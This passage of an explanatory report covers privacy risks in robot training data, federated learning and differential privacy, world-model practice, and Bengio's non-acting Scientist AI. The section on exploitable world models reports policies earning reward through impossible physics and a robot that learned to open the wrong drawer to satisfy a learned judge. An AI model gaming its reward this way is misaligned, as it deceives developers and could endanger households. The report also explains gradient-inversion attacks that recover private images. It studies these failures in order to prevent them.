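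Even perfect blurring of everyone in view does little to protect the person wearing the camera, whose face is rarely visible anyway. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to match first-person clips by wearer or place. Given one clip, the best model found another by the same wearer 81% of the time, compared with 0.6% by chance. A different model found a clip from the same place 89% of the time. Recognising the room may explain part of the success at matching wearers, but the best model still matched them 72% of the time on a separate collection filmed in people's homes. Models without special training scored only 5% for wearers and 29% for places in the paper's detailed results, although its abstract suggests that they can do the task. An attacker therefore needs labelled examples to train on, which a company with a large collection already has.

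### Keeping positions in place of images

A developer can extract the positions of hands and objects and then delete the video. This removes faces, text and skin colour and may preserve most of what the robot needs. In the GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 experiment described earlier, most of the improvement came from arm and finger positions. Models that learn from the images themselves would lose much more.

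The remaining numbers are still personal, because people have different body proportions and move differently. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 134 papers on motion data from virtual-reality and similar headsets. Researchers have used such data to infer people's identity, demographic group and health. Walking style, or *gait*, was a known way to identify people before these headsets existed. In one study, 100 seconds of head and hand movements were enough to identify 55,541 headset users with 94% accuracy. Robot-training collections often include head and hand movements too.

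Altering the movements helps, but it also makes them less useful. Carr, Che and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, worked with recordings of 40 people in the form of moving joint positions. They compared several ways of disguising the movements, then trained one program to identify the person and another to recognise the action from the disguised data:

| Data released | Person identified | Action recognised |
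|---|---|---|
| Original joint positions | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| An earlier method that alters each frame separately | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| MIRAGE, which also uses past frames | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| Movement transferred to another person's skeleton | 12.2% | 55.4% |

The strongest attack on MIRAGE identified 49.3% of people, compared with 2.5% by guessing, and Carr and colleagues say that MIRAGE "does not anonymize". They also show that a weak test can mislead. One program identified only 10% of people after MIRAGE because it was trained only on the original movements. An attacker who can run the disguising software could train a program on its output, so a developer should test against that attack.

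Action recognition is also an easier test than robot control. A program can recognise pouring even when the hands appear slightly out of place, but Hughes and colleagues note that a depth error of about one centimetre is about as much error as a simple gripper can tolerate. Any disguise that moves the fingers that far could make the data useless for grasping.

### Processing on the device

A phone, camera hat or robot can extract hand positions from its video, then delete the video before any data leaves the home. The company then has no footage for an employee to browse or a thief to steal, but the data it receives can still reveal private information. Fan and colleagues give the example of a robot that hides every face but keeps a log of its movements. Frequent trips to fetch medicine for tremors would suggest that somebody has Parkinson's disease.

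Data can still reveal what was recorded after it is compressed into a form that people can't read. Many AI systems represent a passage of text as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) warn that attackers can sometimes recover the text from those numbers.

Local processing also has practical drawbacks. A battery-powered device can run only fairly small models, and deleted video can't be reprocessed. Hughes and colleagues keep the face-blurred video from all six cameras so that better software can extract the hand positions again. A developer who wants to delete video recorded in homes could first improve the software on footage from a mock kitchen. Local storage also prevents staff from checking the data centrally for errors or misuse (see "When supervising the system means watching people").

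The household must also trust whoever controls the device. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that the maker of a headset can access movement data before any software protects it, and may be able to switch the protection off. The same is true of the maker of a robot that updates its software overnight.

### Federated averaging, step by step

If the recordings stay in the home, some of the training has to happen there too. In *federated learning*, each device trains on its own data and sends only changes to the model. The standard method, *federated averaging*, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, works like this:

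1. A central server sends the current model to a selection of homes.
2. Each device trains its copy for a while on local recordings.
3. Each device returns its changed model, or just the changes, called an *update*.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to homes with more data.
5. The server sends out the new model, and the cycle repeats.

If home k has nₖ clips, all the selected homes together have n, and wₖ is the model that home k returns, the new model is

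w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Suppose three homes with 100, 300 and 600 clips return 2.4, 2.0 and 1.9 for one of the model's numbers. The new value is 0.1 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.98. The server does this for every number in the model.

No video leaves the homes, but an update can still contain it in another form. Each unit in a network's first layer multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant called a bias. Training calculates how much to change each weight and the bias. The change for a weight equals the change for the bias multiplied by the pixel value, so anyone who sees both changes can divide the weight's by the bias's to get the pixel. For example, if the bias changes by 0.5 and two weights change by 0.1 and 0.4, the pixels were 0.2 and 0.8.

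This division gives an exact result when the update comes from one training step on one image. Training for many steps on many images mixes the values together, but an attacker can still guess some images, calculate the update they would produce and adjust them until that update matches the real one. Zhu, Liu and Han used this approach in 2019 to reconstruct photographs and text from small batches. Larger batches and longer local training make reconstruction harder but don't guarantee that it will fail.

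*Secure aggregation* stops the server from seeing individual updates. In a simple version, two homes agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so both updates look random but their total is correct. The total can still reveal something unusual about one home, especially if only a few took part. The finished model may also have memorised some of the data.

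Federated learning also uses a lot of bandwidth. An update for a three-billion-parameter model takes about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training requires many rounds. Fan and colleagues add that the method has security weaknesses in changing environments. For example, a faulty or malicious robot can send a harmful update, and the server can't examine the recordings used to compute it.

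### What differential privacy guarantees

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can affect the finished model, whatever attack somebody later tries. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data and the other doesn't. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

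P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and smaller values give stronger protection. The number δ (delta) allows a small exception to the limit and should be far below one divided by the number of people. If both are 0, the person's data make no difference, so a model trained this way on everyone would learn nothing.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including the person's data can make any result at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. If a burglar initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a household took part, studying the model could make the burglar at most about 73% sure, because odds of 1 to 1 can rise only to 2.7 to 1.

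Developers usually achieve this by adding noise during training:

1. Pick a random group of people and calculate the change to the model that each person's data would suggest. This change is called a *gradient*.
2. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C, so that nobody can have more than a set influence.
3. Add the gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Divide by the size of the group, change the model accordingly and repeat.
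5. Keep track of the privacy loss over all the steps, and stop when it reaches the chosen ε.

How much accuracy the noise removes depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose C is 1 and the noise added to each number in the total has a typical size of 1. In a group of 1,000 people, one person can shift the average by at most 0.001, and the noise in each number of the average is also about 0.001. In a group of 10, the noise is about 0.1, which can hide what the people have in common as well as how they differ. Differential privacy therefore works best with a little data from each of many people, which conflicts with the aim of recording as few people as possible.

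The noise also affects larger models more, because it is added to every parameter. With a billion parameters and 1,000 people, the combined noise would be about 32 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. Training can still make progress because the noise tends to cancel out over many steps, but it needs very large groups and a lot of computing.

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters, was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when it came out in September 2025. Google reported that it performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. A robot policy might lose more or less performance than that, so a developer would have to measure the effect on the robot's own tasks.

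### Why the household must be the unit

The definition does not specify whose data must be missing from D′. Treating each clip as a separate "person" makes ε look small but can leave a family with no useful protection.

Suppose a company trains a robot with ε = 1 per clip and δ = 0. Adding or removing one clip changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. A household that gave 500 clips has to consider the effect of removing all of them. Each removal can add another factor of e, so the guarantee for the household is only

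ε = 500 × 1 = 500

The corresponding factor, e^500, is about 10^217, a limit too large to rule anything out. The model might not reveal anything about the family, but the guarantee no longer gives them any reason to think so.

Setting ε to 0.002 per clip would bring the household's total back to 1 but would require far more noise. It is better to combine all the clips from one household into a single gradient and limit its length, which makes the household the unit of privacy protection. Federated learning suits this method because each home already sends one combined update. The device can limit the update's length and the server can add the noise, although households must then trust the server to add it.

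VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has the same weakness as the clip-based one. Google reported an ε of at most 2, but that bound applies to a single passage of 1,024 tokens. Somebody whose writing filled 500 passages has a much weaker guarantee.

Guaranteeing privacy for each household can give too little protection to someone who appears in several. If a cleaner appears in recordings from five homes and each home has a guarantee of ε = 1, the cleaner's guarantee is only ε = 5, which means the cleaner's data could change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to about 148. The developer could treat all five homes as one unit or leave the cleaner out of the recordings. Differential privacy also limits only what the trained model reveals, so the developer's employees can still watch any original video it stores.

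### Sending lessons instead of recordings

*Robot World's Hidden Prize* (2026), an essay written with substantial help from language models, proposes that home robots send only short lessons to a central system. Each robot would compress its experience locally and filter out private details. The central system would combine lessons from the whole fleet to improve a shared model, then send that model back to the robots. The essay reports no experiment, and its author does not vouch for every detail, so it is best read as a design to test.

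Some of its sample lessons are much safer to share than others:

| Lesson | Risk | What the robot could send |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of cup tips easily | Low if many homes report it | Type of cup, where the robot pushed it, whether it tipped |
| A floor is slippery when wet | An unusual floor could identify a home | Common flooring material, wet or dry, whether the robot slipped |
| Children of a certain age use a phrase in an unusual sense | A family's invented word could identify a child | Nothing |
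| A gesture usually comes before a request for help | It could reveal one resident's disability | Nothing, unless the resident has joined a separate study |

Lessons would be safest if robots reported them on a fixed form with a limited choice of answers. A free-text box would let a robot report that "the boy in the blue room hides his tablets", which is short but still reveals private information. The form should also leave out exact times and anything that links several lessons to the same home.

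Differential privacy loses much less accuracy when the answers are fixed, because the centre only needs to count them. Suppose 1,000 homes each answer yes or no to 20 lessons, and each household has a total ε of 1. Each lesson can use 0.05, which requires noise with a typical size of about 20. If 400 homes report that a cup tips easily, the published count might be 380 or 420, which is accurate enough to be useful, but the noise would hide a report from only three homes.

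It is hard to decide how much detail a lesson should keep. As with the 200 pots earlier, a lesson about lids and spills would be misleading unless it included the heat. But each added condition divides the homes into smaller groups, where noise distorts the results more and unusual households are easier to recognise. Lessons also leave out exact finger movements, so they might help a robot plan where to put a cup, but probably not how to grip it.

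Several people have to check the lessons, because nobody involved normally sees everything. A household can read the outgoing messages and block some of them, but it can't easily tell what a company could infer by combining a year's worth. The company can look for strange patterns across homes, but without the recordings it can't tell whether a particular lesson is true. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend *information-flow control*, in which labels stay attached to data as a system combines them. A robot could label anything derived from a child's speech and keep it in the home, even after rewriting it as a lesson, but only if the labels survive every step.

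An outside auditor could test the whole system in a staged home where nobody lives. The auditor could leave a fake prescription on the counter, have an actor use an invented family word, and put a cup where the robot is likely to knock it over. Afterwards, the auditor could compare everything the robot sent with what happened, looking for leaked secrets and false lessons. The test would also have to cover the essay's exception for emergencies, in which a robot may send more than a lesson. If an actor pretends to fall, the robot should send only what a rescuer needs, and the household should be able to see afterwards exactly what it sent.

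## Practising in simulators and learned world models

A robot that has learned to wash plates from recordings still has to practise, because the recordings show human hands and mostly successful attempts. In a simulation, it can drop thousands of plates without breaking any real ones. This practice helps only if simulated plates slip, tip and fall much as real ones do.

### Written physics and learned predictions

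In a *hand-built simulator*, programmers specify the shape, weight and friction of each object. The policy chooses a movement, the simulator calculates the result using equations for motion and contact, and a rule in the code gives a reward when, say, the plate's coordinates are inside the rack. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded movements more likely. This practice is cheap. Liu's *The Value of Data in Embodied Artificial Intelligence* cites figures from 2022 that put an hour of sensor data from a real self-driving car at $180 and a simulated hour at $2.20.

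A *learned world model* replaces the simulator's equations with a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next image. A policy can practise on these predictions much as it would in a simulator. But a predicted image contains no coordinates to check, so a second network usually has to judge whether the plate is in the rack, and its errors also affect the training.

With either method, a developer can boil the same pot twice under identical conditions except for the lid, which a cook can't do with a real pot. Comparing the two runs establishes what caused the spill in the simulation, but the finding holds for a real pot only if the simulation accurately represents whatever affects spilling.

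### Varying the simulator's settings

Hand-built simulators have worked well for years in teaching robots to walk. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on chip maker NVIDIA's website, describes a shift towards training robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. These tasks are more sensitive to the *reality gap*, the differences between a simulator and the world in physics, lighting and unexpected events.

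The standard remedy is *domain randomisation*, which means changing the simulator's settings, such as friction and lighting, from one practice run to the next. Let J(π, ξ) be the average reward that policy π earns under settings ξ. Domain randomisation trains the policy to maximise the average of J over a range of settings, whereas ordinary training maximises J under one best guess at ξ.

A two-fingered gripper holding a half-kilogram plate by its faces shows why this helps. Friction has to support the plate's weight of about 4.9 newtons, so each finger must press with a force of at least 4.9 / (2μ), where μ is the coefficient of friction. That is 4.9 newtons for a dry plate with μ = 0.5 and about 12 for a wet one with μ = 0.2. A policy that practised only with dry plates might learn to use 6 newtons and drop a wet plate. If μ varies between 0.2 and 0.6 during practice, the policy has to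 squeeze with about 12 newtons every time or learn to tighten its grip when a plate starts to slip. Tightening is better because 12 newtons might crack a wine glass, but it requires a sensor that can detect slipping.

The developer still has to choose the range. A range that is too narrow may exclude the real plate, and one that is too wide may produce a clumsy policy that grips everything hard. The obvious way to set the range is to take a few measurements on a test bench. Randomisation also can't add something the programmers left out of the simulator, such as soap foam.

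Another way to narrow the gap is to copy the real place into the simulator, as the HomeBody robot did with its scans of a kitchen. Scans of people's homes need the same protection as video. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), from the company World Labs, describes software that turns one physical task into many simulated variations for training and testing. The roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is confident that this approach, built around a traditional physics simulator, will win. He expects robots to improve as language models did, first by imitation and then by trial and error in artificial environments. The evidence so far is mixed. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), policies that practised in a learned world model did significantly better on three of four real-robot tasks than policies that practised in a hand-built simulator. The comparison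 covered only one simulator and four tasks, so it doesn't rule out Vedder's prediction.

### Dreamer 4: learning Minecraft without playing it

Finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, because the player first has to gather materials and craft a series of tools. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent built at Google DeepMind that learned to do this in three training phases without playing the game. It had 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, including their screens, their actions and a log of events such as picking up an item.

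1. **Learn to predict video.** One network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers. Another predicts the next list from the earlier ones and the player's actions. In training, it receives frames with random noise added and learns to recover the clean versions. Afterwards it can generate a new frame from pure noise in four passes, which is fast enough to run slightly quicker than the game on a single graphics processor.
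2. **Learn actions and rewards.** The researchers used the event log to label 20 tasks. Given a task, the model learned to predict what the player would do next, which gave it a first policy, and whether the task had succeeded, which gave it a reward. Information about the task could affect the choice of action but not the predicted world. Otherwise the model might have learned that trees fall whenever the task is to collect wood, even if nobody chops them.
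3. **Improve in imagination.** Starting from a recorded moment, the policy chooses actions, the world model predicts the frames that follow, and the reward predictor scores them. The world model itself no longer changes.

The third phase also uses an estimate of the future reward to expect from each moment. Training makes an action more likely if the imagined run goes on to earn more than this estimate, and less likely if it earns less. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from what the human players did, which also keeps it near situations that the recordings cover.

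Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found a diamond after learning from recordings alone. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Practice in imagination also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, with larger gains for harder items. However, the researchers supplied the order of the sub-tasks during the test, so the agent did not have to work out the plan.

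A second experiment tested how much of the video needed action labels, which show the model which changes the player caused. The researchers trained models on all 2,541 hours but supplied the actions for only some of them. They scored the predictions on a scale from 0%, for a model with no action labels, to 100%, for a model with all of them:

| Hours with action labels | Score on pixel differences (PSNR) | Score on local image patterns (SSIM) |
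|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% |

A model given action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape also reached 76% and 80% in two strange regions of the game that it had seen only in unlabelled video. These scores measure how well the model predicted images. The agent that found diamonds had all the action labels, and nobody has shown that an agent could find them with only 100 hours of labels.

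The results weaken the second step of the opening argument, that getting data by acting needs autonomy. The agent didn't act in the game until it was fully trained, and the experiment on labels suggests that most of what a model needs can come from watching. But people still had to make the recordings. Its predecessor, Dreamer 3, learned to find diamonds without human recordings, from 1,400 hours of practice in the game, although its controls for crafting were simplified.

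The recordings used to train Dreamer 4 amount to little more than one person's working year, and they reveal almost nothing about the players' lives. Learning about homes would take more recordings, because homes aren't built from standard blocks that obey the same rules everywhere, as Minecraft worlds are. Those recordings would also show the family. A kitchen also has no equivalent of the game's log of each success. Even in Minecraft, the model was "far from a full clone of the game", in the paper's words. A person could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it, but its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

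### V-JEPA 2: mostly web video, with a little robot data

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar division of data to real robot arms. The team first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict a compressed description of them. The model doesn't have to predict pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. The team then used under 62 hours of video of a teleoperated robot arm, including failed attempts, to train a second network to predict how the description changes when the arm moves.

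This system has no separately trained policy. It receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions a that minimise

E(a) = ‖P(a) − z‖₁

where P(a) is the predicted description after those actions, z is the description of the goal picture, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The computer tries 800 possible actions, concentrates the next batch around the best ones and repeats this ten times. The arm then makes one move, takes a new picture and plans again. Each move takes 16 seconds to plan.

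Assran and colleagues tested their world model in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. A robot using the model picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials and did the same with a box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for an imitation model. Grasping was less reliable in a separate test, at 65% for the cup and 25% for the box. The researchers had to find a suitable camera position by hand. They also had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, because the model's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

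The system needed very little robot time and no practice in the new laboratories. But the million hours of video came largely from YouTube, which raises the same consent problem as all public web video.

### Results on real robots in 2026

Several papers used world models to improve policies, then tested those policies on physical robots. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) compares training that uses a world model's feedback with imitation alone. *WorldSample* (2026) adds generated experience to a limited amount of real practice. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) compares practice in a world model before and after repairs to how the model predicts the results of actions.

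| Work | Comparison | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | Imitation alone → with world-model feedback | 43.4% → 75.1% |
| *WorldSample* | Real practice alone → with generated experience | 56% → 82% |
| *A Case of Mistaken Identity* | Original world model → repaired world model | 46.0% → 76.5% |

The last comparison is the most carefully controlled. It used 50 trials in each of four scenes, with the same object positions for both policies and an operator who did not know which policy was running. The repair also shows how the two types of simulation can complement each other. It used examples from a hand-built simulator, which, unlike a real kitchen, can be reset to exactly the same state to test a different action.

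A small amount of real data can greatly improve a world model. *GroundedDream* (2026) trained one on 80 real-robot runs. Practice in that model raised success by 20 points over the starting policy, and by 12 points over practice in a version without the paper's physics correction.

### World models as intermediaries

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Sherry Yang (2026) argues that agents should normally practise in a world model, because real attempts by robots are slow or expensive. They would enter the real world only occasionally, to collect data and check the results.

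Slow feedback is a problem even if a developer can tolerate the delay. Training on other attempts may continue before the result of a robot's attempt arrives, so the result describes an outdated policy. Standard methods correct for this by comparing how likely the old and new policies are to choose the action. If every update makes an action 5% more likely, 50 updates make it about 11 times as likely, and a few results with ratios that large can then dominate the training. A world model supplies results quickly enough to avoid this.

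Yang also wants developers to use each real attempt to improve the world model as well as the agent. This matters for safety because if an agent breaks a plate and developers use the record to improve only one policy, they may need another broken plate to train the next. If they add the record to the world model, they can use it to train every later policy.

An agent that practises on somebody's live computer account could move money or read messages. A simulated account would prevent that, but it would protect privacy only if the simulation contained nobody's private data. Yang suggests taking realistic practice tasks from logs of people using computers, and those logs would need the safeguards described in the previous section.

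### Policies that exploit the model's errors

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot entirely in a learned world model to lift a box by its soft handle. Some early policies earned high rewards by physically impossible means. In one run, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the predicted reward, so it tends to find mistakes in the model that ordinary accuracy tests would miss.

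The researchers used this to find the model's mistakes. They ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and retrained the model on the recordings. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours to the original 16.5 hours of robot data. People also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to look for faults. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for a policy that only imitated demonstrations, so the benefit on this task is unclear. The benefit was clearer when a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. The policy that practised in the model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, while the imitation policy never got the cube fully inside. None of this required filming households, but each model covered only one task in a laboratory.

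Patching is unlikely to remove every such error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. For example, it might predict that a robot will save 95% of plates by snatching them and 85% by lifting them slowly, when the true figures are 10% and 80%. The paper proves that if the set of possible policies is large enough, a model is essentially bound to be exploitable unless it ranks them all correctly or is useless because it rates them all the same.

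The proof doesn't show that training will find such a pair, or that the mistake will be large. The paper also derives a safe planning horizon, within which a model can keep any ranking errors small. The horizon matters because longer predictions have more chances to go wrong. In a simplified case with a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100.

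A developer can test the ranking directly by running several policies both in the model and on the robot. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends this because a model can produce convincing video and still rank the wrong policy first. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks. Both world models tested predicted success rates that were too high, but the improved model followed the real differences between policies more closely. The test included only five real runs per policy on each task. Random guessing would also put three policies in the right order one time in six, so a developer should compare more than three.

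Another check is whether the model's predictions respond to the action. A model may have learned that a hand near a cup usually picks it up, and may predict this even when the command is to pull the hand away. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tests for such errors. On four real tasks, policies that practised in a model that followed actions better had final success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher, with each rate based on 25 trials.

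The learned model that assigns rewards can also be wrong. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot practised opening a particular drawer while a learned model judged its performance from camera images. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. A developer who checked only the success rate would have missed this error, which could be dangerous in a home if the wrong drawer contained medicine.

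The paper's solution is to edit the images so that every object not named in the instruction is back where it started, then score the attempt again. A robot that opened only the wrong drawer now appears to have done nothing, so it earns no reward. Developers can also predict the problem before training by checking how the judge scores the untrained policy's failures.

### Rare events that the data leave out

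A world model learns little about events that its recordings don't contain, and careless selection of recordings makes this worse. If a data company pays only for clips in which the cook pours the soup successfully, the model may learn that soup always lands in the bowl. To avoid such "optimistic generations", Hafner and colleagues trained the predictions on a random sample of all the recorded play, and used stretches in which somebody completed a task to train the policy.

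The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) uses a world model that learned from other video to simulate events its fleet has never recorded, such as meeting an elephant or a tornado. By February 2026, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and billions more in simulation. The new model is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of video, and can generate both camera images and laser-scanner readings. Engineers can also use it to test what would have happened on a recorded drive if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way.

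One of Waymo's published examples shows a suburban cul-de-sac covered in still floodwater. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems.

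The accident shows why a developer can't treat a simulated flood as proof that a car can handle floods. Still water in a cul-de-sac is a different problem from deep water on a fast road, and a simulator can test the second case only after somebody thinks of it. The filing doesn't mention simulation, so the accident is not evidence that the world model failed. Waymo's immediate remedy was to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on fast roads.

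Developers can look for gaps in a world model by having it predict the same event several times. The spread of the predictions is a useful warning if it is about as large as their typical error. Amigo and colleagues found that the ratio of spread to error was 0.665 for their humanoid's large world model and 0.275 for a smaller one. The smaller model's predictions therefore agreed with one another far more than their accuracy justified, and policies that practised in small models of this type failed in all their real trials. Because a low spread does not guarantee safety, developers should also stage some of the rare events that worry them most, with a dummy in place of a child.

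### Contact and soft materials

Touch is difficult for both hand-built and learned simulators. Amigo and colleagues cite gravel shifting in a bag, a drinks can bending as somebody pulls the tab, and a T-shirt folding. To simulate these by hand, programmers would have to describe an enormous number of moving parts, and the results might still not match reality. A model that learns from video doesn't need hand-written equations, but video doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed.

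*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* points out that a slight mistake in shape or force can change whether a grasp or an insertion succeeds. Overall image scores can hide such mistakes because most of each image is static background. Developers should therefore score the moments around contact separately and compare the predicted result with the result on a test bench. If the two disagree, force sensors may help more than extra video. Even with both real practice and generated experience, WorldSample reached only 42% on the hardest of its five tasks, up from 10%.

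### How many real trials remain

A million simulated trials can estimate very precisely how often a policy succeeds in the simulator, but they can't reveal an error present in all of them. Only real trials can do that, and a handful is not enough. Eight successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. To be 95% confident that a robot drops fewer than one plate in a hundred, a developer needs about 300 real attempts without a drop, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

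At a minute each, 300 trials on a bench with nobody within reach take five hours, much less time than learning the whole skill there would. The earlier trials used to correct a world model are riskier, because they deliberately run policies that have learned to rely on impossible physics. These trials need strict limits on force, speed and space (see "Letting a system act in the real world within limits").

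## Training a system that predicts but does not act

Practice in a simulator still ends with a policy that acts in somebody's home. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposes building systems that never act at all. A *Scientist AI* would learn to explain and predict the world from a fixed collection of evidence, and would leave every action to people or to separate software that people can inspect. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build one, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

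### Understanding without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that people are likely to lose control of an AI system only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. They use "goal" to mean a preference for one outcome over another, such as a chess program's preference for winning. The Scientist AI they propose would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to answer a question with a probability.

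Such a system could still understand people's goals. It might predict that a visitor with a headache will open the medicine drawer, without having any use for the medicine. One part would propose theories about cause and effect, and another would use them to answer questions. The system would keep several theories at once and give more weight to those that explain the evidence better, so its answers should be less certain when there is little evidence.

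A system that can't act can't run experiments, such as pulling on a fridge door to see which way it opens, so people have to run them. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system works out which experiments would best distinguish its theories, people carry them out, and the results become part of the data. The system ranks experiments by *information gain*, which is how much the result should reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right.

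The pots of pasta from earlier show how this works. Suppose the cameras missed the heat, and the system gives equal weight to two theories: that only heat causes spills, and that only lids do. The gain from one more pot is then

gain = H(average of the two forecasts) − average of H(each forecast)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures, in bits, how uncertain a yes-or-no result with probability p is.

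| Next pot | Chance of a spill if only heat matters | Chance if only lids matter | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cook decides to cover it | 74% | 74% | 0 bits |
| A coin toss decides that it gets a lid | 50% | 74% | 0.045 bits |
| Someone covers a pot on low heat | 10% | 74% | 0.33 bits |

Filming another pot in the usual way doesn't help decide between the two theories, because both make the same forecast. Covering a pot on low heat provides about seven times as much information as the coin toss. A system that chooses experiments well could therefore reduce the number of real trials needed, even though it doesn't carry them out itself.

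Nobody can list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to suggest some. The Scientist AI would imagine an experiment, pick one of its theories and use it to predict the result. The network would learn from many imagined results which experiments tend to be informative, without anyone running a real one. A second copy of the Scientist AI would reject dangerous or unethical suggestions. The researchers also want to rule out experiments that tamper with the source of the information, which a plan to adjust the kitchen thermometer might do.

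LawZero's later overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a more passive system, with no drive to settle a question by experiment. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions. For a pot covered after a coin toss, that gives a 62% chance of a spill. This is an honest estimate, but the cook still doesn't know whether lids cause spills. The two accounts are consistent if a person or separate software decides whether to investigate, as in LawZero's main technical paper.

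### From claims to probabilities

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the design in mathematical detail.

First, software rewrites every source to separate "someone claimed X" from "X", a step Bengio and colleagues call *contextualization*. If a cooking website states that a wooden spoon laid across a pot prevents spills, the record becomes "this website stated on this date that a wooden spoon prevents spills". Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results count as facts. The system then has to estimate whether the spoon works, and it must consider "the spoon works" as one possible explanation for the website's claim.

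Contextualization should make the system harder to mislead by repetition. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that many web pages stating that the Earth is flat can teach an ordinary language model to repeat the claim. A Scientist AI would learn more about the people who write such pages. Contextualization should also make it less likely to copy human goals, because it would treat a threat or plea in the data only as a record of what somebody wrote.

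The central component, the *Predictor*, learns from these records. Its output Q(y | x) is its estimate of the probability that statement y is true, given x. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, for example, the question is whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. The Predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*

P(y | x, D)

which is the probability of y after combining the whole dataset D and the context x with a set of starting assumptions, called the *prior*. The prior favours short theories. If a theory needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda, for instance, it starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely.

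For difficult questions, another component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, like the steps of an argument, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. The Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder for a long-term plan to develop.

### No reward for what an answer causes

Rewarding a forecaster for being right after the event is risky because it could make its own forecast come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts a defeat and then plays badly. Bengio and colleagues therefore require *consequence invariance*, which means that nothing in the Predictor's training, including the choice of which version to keep, may depend on the effects of its answers. Training scores the Predictor only on how closely it matches what the fixed dataset supports.

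The formal definition uses reshuffled futures. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the probabilities in the prior. Let σQ be the Predictor with its answers rearranged to match. A training score J is consequence-invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every such σ. If developers gave the Predictor a higher score for causing one future than for causing an equally likely one, swapping the two would change the score and break the rule.

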